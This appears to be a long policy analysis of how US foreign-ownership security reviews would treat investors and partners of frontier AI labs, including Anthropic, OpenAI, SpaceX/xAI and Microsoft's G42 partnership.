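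Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but no general vote. In November 2026, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N to seven companies. The only foreign buyer was TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic (2026) did not break down the purchases, but Zinner reports that Google, AMD and Broadcom bought about $13.5 billion. Even if TSMC Partners bought all the rest, its purchase would be under 4% of Class N, which is below the form's 5% threshold unless it already owned Class N shares.

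Non-voting shares are safest while the original partner keeps them, because Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when their owner sells to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold a third of its 14.6% stake to a foreign fund, the fund would own 6% or 7% of Class A. Anthropic would then have to report the fund's stake, even though no new shares had been created and Anthropic had sold none.

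Contracts can also give a partner rights that its shares do not. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Amazon's 14.6% stake is above that cap, but it would fall to about 10.5% if everyone exercised their options and similar rights, so the contract probably counts those too. Google and Amazon are American, and no foreign party is known to have the same terms. A foreign investor with Google's right would have to appear under Question 5, even if all its shares were non-voting.

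### OpenAI: a foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI and can replace them at any time. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At that time, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later funding rounds will have changed these percentages, but they did not give investors the foundation's power over appointments.

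SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is OpenAI's largest known foreign shareholder. It said in early 2026 that another $30 billion investment would bring its total to about $65 billion and its stake to about 13%. That stake is several times MGX's likely stake in Anthropic and far above the 5% threshold. SoftBank is not known to have a right to name a director or veto decisions. OpenAI has not published its investor agreements, so a side letter could change the analysis.

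A foreign investor without a board seat can still make billions of dollars in funding depend on a decision about who controls a lab. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its reorganization by the end of the year. OpenAI already wanted to reorganize, so the condition may not have changed OpenAI's decision.

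OpenAI and SoftBank also each own half of a Japanese joint venture that sells OpenAI's products to businesses, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman of their Stargate data-center project. OpenAI would therefore have to answer yes to Question 2, about its foreign holdings, as well as to Questions 1 and 5.

Several other facts favor SoftBank. It is a private company, Japan is a US ally, and the two countries have had an agreement on protecting classified military information since 2007. The US government also let SoftBank buy control of the phone company Sprint in 2013, and SoftBank accepted a government-approved security director on Sprint's board.

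If OpenAI applied for a facility clearance on these facts, the most likely outcome would be a special board resolution. A plain resolution would cover the shares but might not cover the joint venture and other contracts. A security control agreement would become more likely if SoftBank turned out to have a right to a board seat, and a veto over budgets or new funding could lead to stricter measures. This is an interpretation of the rules, because DCSA has not published a decision on SoftBank's stake.

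Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than SoftBank does, but it is an American company and therefore not a foreign interest. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If a foreign company had a similar contract, its access to the technology would be a greater worry than its votes, because OpenAI's foundation could outvote it but might have no right to end the license.

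The foundation's control also depends on an agreement that OpenAI could try to change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to list at a good price. If the foundation lost its exclusive power to appoint directors, a 13% shareholder would gain influence without buying more shares.

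### SpaceX: one controlling shareholder

Before SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity but 79% of its votes, because some shares carry more votes than others. The merger gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company, and the June listing added about 4% more shares. If Musk had received none of these new shares, and they carried as many votes on average as the old ones, he would still have had about 60% of the votes. His true share is probably higher, because he owned a large part of xAI.

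Musk has enough votes to elect SpaceX's whole board under ordinary voting rules, so a foreign fund with 1% of the stock would have no realistic chance of choosing a director without his agreement. SpaceX also launches American spy satellites, which almost certainly requires a facility clearance, so the government must have accepted its ownership in some form. Those earlier reviews might not cover investors who became shareholders through xAI. Whether SpaceX knows who all its shareholders are is a separate problem.

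### Does American control neutralize foreign investors?

The rules partly support the argument that a foreign minority stake does not matter when Americans firmly control the company, because a company with a strong American founder may not need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. At Anthropic and SpaceX, the argument almost fully holds for an investor that has only ordinary shares.

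A founder with 60% of the votes can defeat any proposal from a foreign fund, but those votes don't limit the information the fund can get under its contract. Founder control may even make sharing easier, because a founder who wants to please an investor can approve a briefing without persuading many other people.

Dependence on the next funding round is another weakness, though a smaller one at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 30. No single foreign investor has much power over Anthropic in the near term, although this could change if revenue fell short of expectations. At OpenAI, the foundation's votes do not provide the money the company needs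 for data centers.

The controllers may also have foreign ties. Tesla, which Musk runs, makes a large share of its cars in Shanghai and needs Chinese officials' cooperation. Those officials could pressure Tesla to get something from SpaceX, although there is no public evidence that they have. Tesla is American, so this connection might appear on SpaceX's form only under the catch-all Question 9. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in 2025, has a more ordinary tie. He leads an American investment firm that helped set up an AI infrastructure partnership with MGX. That is a normal business relationship and no sign that he takes instructions from Abu Dhabi, but a reviewer would want to know about it.

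A controller's citizenship matters too, because permanent residents count as foreign interests. If one of seven founders with a joint controlling vote were a permanent resident, DCSA would have to consider that person's power over the company, even if no foreign government were involved. Strong American control makes it more important to examine the controllers, because fewer independent shareholders could stop them.

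### What a stock listing changes

Going public usually ends many of the rights that give a small investor influence. Under the NVCA's model investors' rights agreement, the rights to receive information, inspect the company, appoint an observer and invest in later rounds all end immediately before the initial public offering. The company then generally tells investors only what it files publicly. Anthropic's agreement may differ from the model, and a listing does not automatically end a separate commercial contract, so DCSA would still need to read both.

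In the model, investors give up their Delaware-law right to inspect a company's books and records, but only until the company lists its shares. After that, a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect them, and a court can decide what the company must provide. A request to investigate mismanagement might succeed, but a request for model weights almost certainly would not.

A listing also makes some ownership easier to see. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of listed voting shares must file a Schedule 13D or the shorter Schedule 13G, which is for investors that do not seek to influence control. The Department of Defense form asks companies to attach these filings. The filings omit some holdings that Question 1 covers, because the filing requirement does not apply to a non-voting class such as Anthropic's Class N. Large investment managers also publish quarterly lists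 of their US-listed shares, which can reveal smaller stakes.

At the same time, the company loses control over who its shareholders are. When FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic could reportedly rule out Saudi buyers. Now anyone with a brokerage account can buy Class A shares. These are usually held in the broker's name, and an owner below 5% may be hard to identify. New public shareholders get no special access, so a hidden 1% holder of a listed lab is normally less worrying than a known 1% holder of a private lab who has a right to technical briefings.

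OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration for a stock market listing but had not decided when to proceed (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A public version of the registration would probably reveal more about SoftBank's rights than any document available now.

### The same 4% stake with three sets of rights

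A hypothetical private AI lab has one class of shares and nine directors. Its American founder controls 60% of the votes, and the lab wants a Secret-level facility clearance. A South Korean state fund buys 4% of the shares. The fund's home country counts in its favor because South Korea is a US ally and has an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information.

If the fund's only rights are to vote and receive dividends, it cannot elect a director and falls below the threshold in Question 1. The lab must still report the purchase agreement under Question 5. DCSA would probably do nothing or ask for a board resolution, and little would change for people at the lab.

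Suppose instead that the fund can send an observer to board meetings. It still has 4% of the votes, but it now receives papers about new models, security problems and government contracts. DCSA might accept a board resolution if the lab promised to remove sensitive papers and keep the observer out of the relevant discussions. If the observer insisted on seeing everything the directors saw, a security control agreement would be easier to justify. The lab could avoid the question by offering the fund quarterly accounts instead of letting it send an observer.

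If the fund has the right to name a director, it has power over an appointment, so the lab must answer yes to Question 4. DCSA would then normally ask for a security control agreement, even though the founder holds 60%. The board would grow from nine to eleven members, and the lab would take on the committee, plans and annual reports that the agreement requires. If the fund later gave up its seat, it would keep its 4% stake, but the lab would need DCSA's approval to end the agreement.

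## What does SpaceX show about finding the true owners?

SpaceX is the closest case to a real trial of the FOCI test at a frontier lab. It builds spy satellites for the US government, and in February 2026 it acquired the AI developer xAI. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its June 2026 listing, some of its contracts require facility clearances, and it could lose classified work if it lost one. SpaceX kept its shareholder list secret while it was private. Most of what the public knows about its Chinese investors comes from a Delaware lawsuit between a fund manager and a Chinese company he had expelled from his fund.

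### Buying through a middleman

Before the listing, SpaceX had a right of first refusal: it could buy any shares a holder offered for sale, and so could decide who became a shareholder. To let employees and early investors cash out, it worked with a few middlemen it trusted, who pooled their clients' money in funds that bought the shares. SpaceX could turn a fund away, but once a fund was a shareholder, SpaceX had no legal power over who bought stakes in the fund.

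Iqbaljit Kahlon, who runs the investment firm Tomales Bay Capital, was one of these middlemen. In *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.*, the trial judge, J. Travis Laster (2025), found that Kahlon did not usually tell SpaceX who his clients were and that SpaceX did not require him to. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, had told Kahlon that the company preferred to avoid investors based in China. But Kahlon testified that such investors were "acceptable" if they invested through vehicles in places such as Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands.

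This was Kahlon's understanding of what SpaceX wanted, and no written policy confirms it. In March 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported Johnsen's testimony that SpaceX had only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He said he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners. In the public part of his deposition, nobody asked him whether an offshore vehicle would make Chinese money acceptable.

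ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about the testimony. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except hiding Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing it for that reason. Foreign investors often use Cayman companies to save tax, but that doesn't explain why the company selling the shares would want them to. The experts also suggested a more innocent reason for hiding the ownership, to keep legal investments out of the press and away from Congress.

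### The LEO Group purchase

In 2021, Kahlon had a chance to buy $528 million of SpaceX shares from an investor who had fallen out with the company. He raised $50 million of the money from Leo Group, a Chinese manufacturing and marketing company listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. According to meeting minutes that ProPublica described in October 2025, he promised Leo Group quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its finance chief.

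The Shenzhen exchange requires listed companies to announce such investments. Kahlon signed a side letter allowing Leo Group to name SpaceX, and Leo Group did so on November 16. Three days later, SpaceX's head of government affairs saw the news coverage. Johnsen told Kahlon that the fund could not buy SpaceX shares while Leo Group was in it. Within three days, Kahlon had expelled Leo Group and returned its money.

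Johnsen worried about a headline saying that Elon Musk had "backing" from a Chinese investor, because competitors for sensitive government contracts could use it against SpaceX. He also mentioned a possible CFIUS review. Kahlon had earlier received legal advice that an indirect investment of this size would not raise a CFIUS problem, but he did not correct Johnsen. SpaceX kept doing business with Kahlon, and in May 2022 the same fund bought $180 million of SpaceX shares.

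Leo Group sued and lost on all but one claim, for which Laster awarded it $1 because Kahlon had not been candid about the expulsion. In July 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld those findings but reversed an award of $15.83 million in legal fees and expenses, according to *Delaware High Court Reverses Nearly $16M Attorney Fee Award In Investment Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026). The case concerned Kahlon's duties to his investor, so the courts did not have to decide whether SpaceX had followed the FOCI rules.

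SpaceX learned about Leo Group because of a Chinese disclosure rule. A private Chinese investor in the same fund would not have had to report to a stock exchange. Kahlon had also brought in Chinese money before without this trouble.

### Chinese names on the share register

In a 2024 deposition, Kahlon said that SpaceX "obviously" had Chinese investors and that some were "directly on the cap table", the company's list of shareholders. A direct stake would be more significant than one held through a middleman's fund, because SpaceX would have known about any shareholder on its own list.

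Kahlon gave no names or amounts in the testimony that became public. He had seen investor lists and had known SpaceX longer than its finance chief had, so he was in a position to know. But he was not a wholly reliable witness. Laster held him to a higher standard of proof because he had let messages auto-delete, and found that his letter to SpaceX about Leo Group contained false statements. The register would settle the question, but SpaceX has not published it.

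### The unsealed investor list

On June 4, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected Kahlon's appeal against unsealing more records (*Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P. v. Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited*). The records that then became public included a list of investors in his funds. ProPublica found at least a dozen with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, who had each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. All of them appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children.

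These stakes were small. Even twelve investments of $40 million each would have come to 1.4% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. Some of the funds may also have owned shares in other companies.

The most notable name is David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi. A company he owned invested $15 million in 2020, which would have bought less than 0.05% of SpaceX at the 2019 valuation. MPCi has backed several of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. The US government sanctioned two satellite companies backed by MPCi for allegedly helping the Russian mercenary organization Wagner. It sanctioned one of them again in May 2026 for allegedly helping Iran attack US forces. Spacety, one of the two companies, has denied supporting Wagner.

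MPCi replied that Su had received no non-public information about SpaceX and that he is a Singapore citizen living there. A 2024 profile reported that he had spent nearly all his time in China over the previous 20 years. He is a foreign interest under the FOCI rules whether he lives in Singapore or China, but DCSA would need to decide how much weight to give China's record as well as Singapore's.

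Kahlon's lawyer said that Tomales Bay had given investors only financial reports on the funds, including quarterly valuations. He also said that most or all of the people on the list were not citizens of any adversary country, and that some with addresses in Russia or China were citizens and residents of the United States or other non-adversary countries. Counting Chinese and Russian investors by address could therefore include people who are neither, and could miss a Chinese investor who uses an address in London.

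The list also includes money linked to Qatar. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office there, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. Kahlon had told Johnsen that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records don't show whose money went into these deals. A separate Cayman company with an address in Doha invested about $10 million, and its owners are unknown.

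### Hidden owners, but no proven leak

Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor who has worked on foreign-investment reviews at the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question is whether investors in China got non-public information about SpaceX's technology or strategy. An investor with interests in Chinese competitors could pass that information to them. By that standard, Su's tiny stake could matter more than a much larger one whose owner received only valuations.

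Kahlon's pitch to Leo Group is the best evidence that investors were offered access. It is not evidence that anyone received access, because Leo Group was in the fund for only about a week. His lawyer's account of what other investors received is untested. The public record contains no proven leak and no example of a Chinese investor changing a SpaceX decision.

In the SpaceX case, people did hide ownership from the public and sometimes from SpaceX itself. The SF 328 that SpaceX filed with the government is not public, so DCSA may have known about the direct Chinese shareholders, if they exist, long before the press did.

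On the published facts, the fund investors alone would probably not lead DCSA to find FOCI. They had no votes in SpaceX, and Musk controls the company. DCSA might want a board resolution, but SpaceX would first need the investors' names. This is an interpretation of the rules, since DCSA has published no finding on SpaceX's investors.

None of these records concerns xAI's models. But the merger gave every remaining SpaceX investor an indirect share of a frontier lab. It also gave xAI's backers, including MGX and Humain, a share of a defense contractor.

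### The Warren and Kim letter

On February 5, 2026, days after SpaceX announced the merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to call for an immediate FOCI review of SpaceX (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also wanted the Pentagon and the Treasury to consider whether CFIUS had jurisdiction over any of the investments.

The senators relied on section 819 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which amends section 847 of the previous year's act, the provision on unclassified defense contracts. Section 819 requires the department to assess and report on contractors' compliance and to have procedures for responding when their ownership changes, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for DoD's Upcoming DFARS Rule on Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Vetting*. SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control,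 or Influence* reports that Congress set a deadline of July 1, 2021 for the necessary contract rule. The department issued a proposed rule almost five years after that deadline.

Section 819 was therefore a good basis for asking whether the Pentagon was checking its contractors, but a weaker one for action against SpaceX, because in February 2026 the department had not yet proposed the contract rule. The senators had a stronger basis in SpaceX's classified work, since the facility clearance rules already require a company to report its foreign owners.

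The senators asked 11 questions, with answers due by February 20. They wanted to know how many shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversaries, who those investors were, and whether they could see non-public information. They also asked whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation, whether the department had reviewed the company, and what DCSA had done about any risks. The senators acknowledged that there was no public information on the percentage of Chinese ownership and no sign that the investors had gained influence.

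The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly. House Democrats had sent Hegseth a similar letter after the March 2025 report, also with no known result. The senators may soon have more leverage, because the new Democratic majority in Congress plans to investigate Musk's businesses. But *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026) lists SpaceX's contracts and its conduct in Ukraine as the likely subjects, not its foreign investors.

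Novelly also reports that SpaceX has carried out roughly 90% of US orbital launches in 2026 and that the government will have no replacement for years. Withdrawing SpaceX's clearance would therefore hurt the government as well as the company. DCSA could still demand names and safeguards, but both sides would know that its strongest penalty was hard to use.

### How layers defeat a percentage

A hypothetical US company is worth $5 billion and has one class of shares. A Chinese businessman puts $60 million into a Cayman company he owns. The Cayman company invests the money in a $200 million Delaware fund, and the fund buys 4% of the US company.

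| Holder | What it owns | What the US company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese businessman | All of the Cayman company | Nothing |
| Cayman company | 30% of the Delaware fund | Nothing, unless the fund's manager shares his client list |
| Delaware fund | 4% of the US company | An American fund with an American manager |

The businessman's share of the US company is 100% × 30% × 4% = 1.2%. If he does the same through five Cayman companies and five funds, his share is 6%, which is above the 5% threshold in Question 1 of the SF 328. Yet the register lists only five American funds with 4% each.

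Question 1 covers indirect holdings, so the correct answer is yes. But the company would answer no in good faith because nobody had told it about the businessman. Since a false answer is a crime only if the company knows it is false, a company has a reason to limit what it asks its funds.

The 6% figure is also a poor measure of the businessman's power. He is only a client of the funds, so their managers would normally vote all the shares. But if he secretly controlled one of the managers, he could direct the votes of that fund's whole 4% stake after investing very little. An investigator has to trace who receives the profits and, separately, who gives the instructions.

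Leo Group's planned investment had even more layers. Its Hong Kong subsidiary invested in Kahlon's Delaware fund. That fund was to pool its money with another Kahlon fund in a third partnership, which would buy the shares. SpaceX was worth about $100 billion at the time, so $50 million would have bought 0.05%, a hundredth of the reporting threshold.

Owners can also use American companies to hide their identities. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company on Kahlon's list of investors, put in about $10 million in 2020. The venture capitalist who signed its incorporation papers co-owned a firm that the Treasury later fined for managing a different investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. A Tomales Bay spokesperson said the oligarch had no part in the SpaceX investment, but the source of the money is still unknown.

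### What look-through disclosure would require

Look-through disclosure means tracing each stake through every fund and company to the people or governments behind it. The law behind the Pentagon's proposed rule requires contractors to disclose their beneficial owners, but it uses the definition from securities law, which is someone with the power to vote or sell the shares. A fund manager usually has that power and a passive client does not, so a company could comply by naming the manager.

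Warren and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in June 2026 that would have changed the definition, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee left that change out of its annual defense bill but adopted their proposal to lower the contract threshold from $5 million to $500,000. The committee also wanted a Pentagon office to look for hidden "adversarial capital". In July, the defense bill was still waiting for action on the Senate floor.

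A full look-through rule would require several additions to a fund's contracts. The manager would have to give the names, citizenship and percentage stakes of all investors, and trace any company among them to its owners. The manager would also have to report new investors quickly, since the proposed rule gives a contractor only three business days to report an ownership change that may put it under FOCI. The fund would need the right to expel any investor who refused to cooperate. Kahlon's fund agreement already let him remove an investor, and after expelling Leo Group he gave SpaceX a list of the fund's remaining investors, so SpaceX could evidently get names when it wanted them.

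Someone would also have to check the answers, because an investor can put shares in a friend's name. If managers did not want companies to see their clients' names, they could send the lists directly to DCSA. That would protect the managers' business, but the company could not then spot a competitor's backer by itself.

The official cost estimates are low. The department's figures in the Federal Register (2026) come to about $8.2 million for the form, the filing system and the checks before each bid. The department expects the rule to affect up to 37,740 companies, so the average is about $218 each, which would pay for about half an hour of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. This average is rough because already cleared companies use the same form, and it excludes the cost of any mitigation.

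Tracing the owners of a company like SpaceX would cost far more. If a lawyer spent five hours on each of 400 fund investors at that rate, the first check would cost $800,000. SpaceX could easily afford that, since it has won at least $10 billion in new government contracts since May 2025. A start-up with the same number of investors and a single $6 million contract would spend 13% of the contract's value on the check. It might also lose investors who want privacy for ordinary reasons, such as a family dispute or fear of kidnapping.

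A less burdensome rule could require full tracing only for investors who receive non-public information, have special rights or own more than a set percentage. It would have covered Leo Group, which was promised company visits, but not a passive investor with $800,000 invested. The fund manager would need to certify what he passes on to investors, because the company may not know what he has promised them.

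A private lab can insist on these terms before it lets a fund buy shares, but a listed company has less control. SpaceX barred investors from mainland China and Hong Kong from buying in its June 2026 offering, citing "regulatory and compliance risks". Other American AI companies have also shut out Chinese investors, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX's ban covered only the initial sale, so it did not remove investors who already held stakes through funds and could not stop anyone from buying shares on the open market afterward.

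## How would the test treat Gulf partnerships such as Microsoft's deal with G42?

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The investment made Microsoft a shareholder in G42 but gave G42 no shares, votes or board seat at Microsoft. A FOCI review would still cover the deal, because the SF 328 requires a company to report its own foreign holdings, outside directorships, contracts and income.

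### When the American company is the shareholder

Microsoft must answer yes to Question 8 because Smith, one of its senior managers, sits on the board of G42, a foreign company. Microsoft's contracts with G42 belong under Question 5. Question 2 applies to foreign holdings of 10% or more. Neither company has published the size of Microsoft's stake, but it would be at least 10% if G42 was worth $15 billion or less after the investment.

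Microsoft earned about $102 billion in net income in its 2025 fiscal year, so G42 would have had to pay it more than $5 billion to reach the single-source threshold in Question 7. Microsoft would have to answer yes to that question anyway, because it gets roughly half its revenue abroad.

These answers would probably not amount to FOCI, because G42 cannot appoint anyone at Microsoft or block any of its decisions. As a G42 director, Smith has to consider G42's interests, which could influence his advice about the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but he is one executive in a very large company. Microsoft runs classified cloud services for US agencies and almost certainly has a facility clearance. DCSA would probably do no more than name G42 in a special board resolution and keep Smith out of classified decisions that concern the UAE. This is an interpretation, since no ruling is public.

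G42 had more trouble as an investor in an American company. In 2021, one of its affiliates bought 1% of the chipmaker Cerebras for $40 million. G42 later became Cerebras's biggest customer and supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. CFIUS cleared a G42 investment in March 2025, but the relationship had already delayed Cerebras's stock listing. Semafor (2025) reported that by December, Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. In a FOCI review, Cerebras's reliance on G42 for revenue would have been a much bigger problem than the 1% stake.

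### G42's Chinese ties

Congress worried more about where Microsoft's technology might end up than about G42's power over Microsoft. In January 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American firms generally cannot supply without a license. He wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). The committee also found that G42 had relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI.

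Some of the concerns were about the Emirati state itself. *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, linked Xiao and other G42 executives to DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking company where the three Americans in the 2021 hacking case had worked. Xiao had also led a firm behind ToTok, a social media app that US intelligence agencies considered an Emirati spy tool. These facts are relevant to the FOCI factor on espionage, but a reviewer who looked only for Chinese influence would miss that.

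G42 had begun to leave China before the Microsoft deal. In 2023, it reached an understanding with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Xiao later said that G42 had divested all its earlier Chinese investments. G42 also agreed to stop using Huawei equipment.

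However, a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took over the investments, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). His private investment firm is also G42's parent company. G42 could truthfully say that it had sold the holdings while its chairman still had influence over them, so DCSA would have to look beyond G42's own accounts.

A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had collected information in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to improve its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye notes that the report cited two sources for the transfer to Huawei. G42 had previously said it had avoided Chinese companies since 2022, so the alleged transfer could have happened before that policy began. The allegation is unproven, but DCSA could consider it without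 waiting for a prosecution.

### The assurance agreement

Microsoft and G42 planned their partnership in two phases. In the first, G42 would use Microsoft's cloud and sell services that ran on AI chips in Microsoft's data center. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the agreement did not authorize the transfer of AI models or chips. Smith said in an interview that the second phase could include exports of model weights (*Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Reuters, reprinted by Free Malaysia Today, 2024). No transfer of frontier weights from Microsoft to G42 is publicly known.

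The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between the two companies despite its name. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with both governments. The table compares its reported terms with those of a technology control plan and a special security agreement.

| Term | Assurance agreement | Technology control plan | Special security agreement |
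|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Microsoft and G42 | The cleared company, with DCSA's approval | The company, its foreign owner and the Defense Department |
| Main target | Chinese access through G42 or its customers | Employees and visitors who are not US citizens | The foreign owner and its representatives |
| Physical access | Security standards, with details unpublished | Badges, escorts and separate work areas | Notice and approval for the owner's visits |
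| Use and resale | No surveillance; customer checks; permission before sharing with other governments or militaries | No general limits on customers | Limits on dealings with the owner's group |
| Board | Smith sits on G42's board | No change | Outside directors outnumber the owner's directors |
| Checks | Microsoft can audit G42 | The company's security officer and DCSA | A government security committee, an annual report and a yearly DCSA meeting |
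| Enforcement | Financial penalties, through arbitration in London | Possible loss of the clearance | Possible loss of the clearance |
| Public text | None | Each plan is usually private | DCSA publishes a sample; signed versions are usually private |

Microsoft does much of the work that DCSA would do under a FOCI agreement, but it has a conflict of interest because, unlike DCSA, it owns part of G42. If an audit found that G42 had served a banned customer, Microsoft would have to penalize a company whose chairman is the host country's national security adviser. It might prefer to fix the problem quietly.

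London arbitration makes the agreement stronger than a promise enforceable only in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft said it could avoid the UAE's legal system and seize G42's assets in many countries. But financial compensation could not undo the theft of model weights.

The US government's role is less clear. In September 2024, Microsoft said that both governments were providing "support and oversight". Smith had earlier described the provisions for the Commerce Secretary's approval as "informal". In a July 2024 letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), two House committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the second phase went ahead, and for much stronger safeguards in that phase. Microsoft later said that it had consulted members of both parties and adapted the agreement to their suggestions, but outsiders can't tell what changed without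 the agreement's text.

The export license for Microsoft's chips gave the government more direct power. The Commerce Department approved it in September 2024, according to Axios's sources. Microsoft had to deny site access to personnel from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and to anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. People from the embargoed countries also could not use the site to train models.

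These conditions resemble a technology control plan, except that such a plan would restrict an Emirati engineer as a non-US citizen, while the reported license terms would let that engineer enter. The license makes sense if the danger is diversion to China, but a FOCI review would also examine what the Emirati government could learn.

### A permission that expires in April 2027

Microsoft's business in the UAE has grown quickly since the deal. In November 2025, the company said its spending there would total $15.2 billion from 2023 through 2029, including its investment in G42. The Biden administration had granted it licenses for chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025, bringing the total to 81,900.

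In November 2025, Commerce then allowed G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. Even if one GB300 did the work of only three A100s, which is a low estimate, the full approval would equal 105,000 A100s, more than all of Microsoft's. The safeguards at Microsoft's site therefore no longer covered most of the computing power at issue.

In return, the government got a better view of G42's operations. By February 2026, G42 was building a monitoring system to let American officials check whether anyone was using its clusters in breach of export rules, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. This could be more useful than an annual audit, because officials could spot a suspicious customer while it was still using the chips. However, G42 builds and runs the system. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for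 Sale* objects that a related G42 compliance framework could let the company define standards that suited its own purchases.

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable export group. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without a license. So can eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), although Microsoft offers Anthropic's models from the UAE. Restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

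G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their permission expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets this to mean that they must move their headquarters to the United States. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

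A move to the United States might satisfy the export rule without satisfying the FOCI test, because a US company that foreigners control is still a foreign interest. Selling a majority stake to Americans would help more, but only if the buyers also gained control. If they bought 51% of G42 but Sheikh Tahnoon stayed on as chairman with a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive, DCSA could still find that he effectively controlled the company. If Microsoft were the buyer, it would own most of the company it was supposed to audit.

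### Stargate UAE and the Saudi project

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, inside a campus that could reach five gigawatts. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. As of late October, the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

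In November 2025, xAI and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, announced plans to build a data center of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and offer xAI's Grok model across the kingdom. Humain invested in xAI a few months later, and xAI's merger with SpaceX turned that investment into a small stake in SpaceX.

| Question | Microsoft in the UAE | Stargate UAE | xAI and Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
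| Who owns the site? | Microsoft owns computing equipment; a G42 subsidiary supplies some data-center capacity | G42 is building it; the full ownership terms are not public | A joint project; the split is not public |
| Who operates it? | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle, under the announced plan | Not settled in public |
| Who can enter? | The 2024 license barred people with specified ties to China or other embargoed states | No public staff list or access rules | No public staff list or access rules |
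| Are frontier weights there? | Very probably, while the machines run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Necessarily, if it runs OpenAI's frontier models | Likely, if it runs current Grok models |

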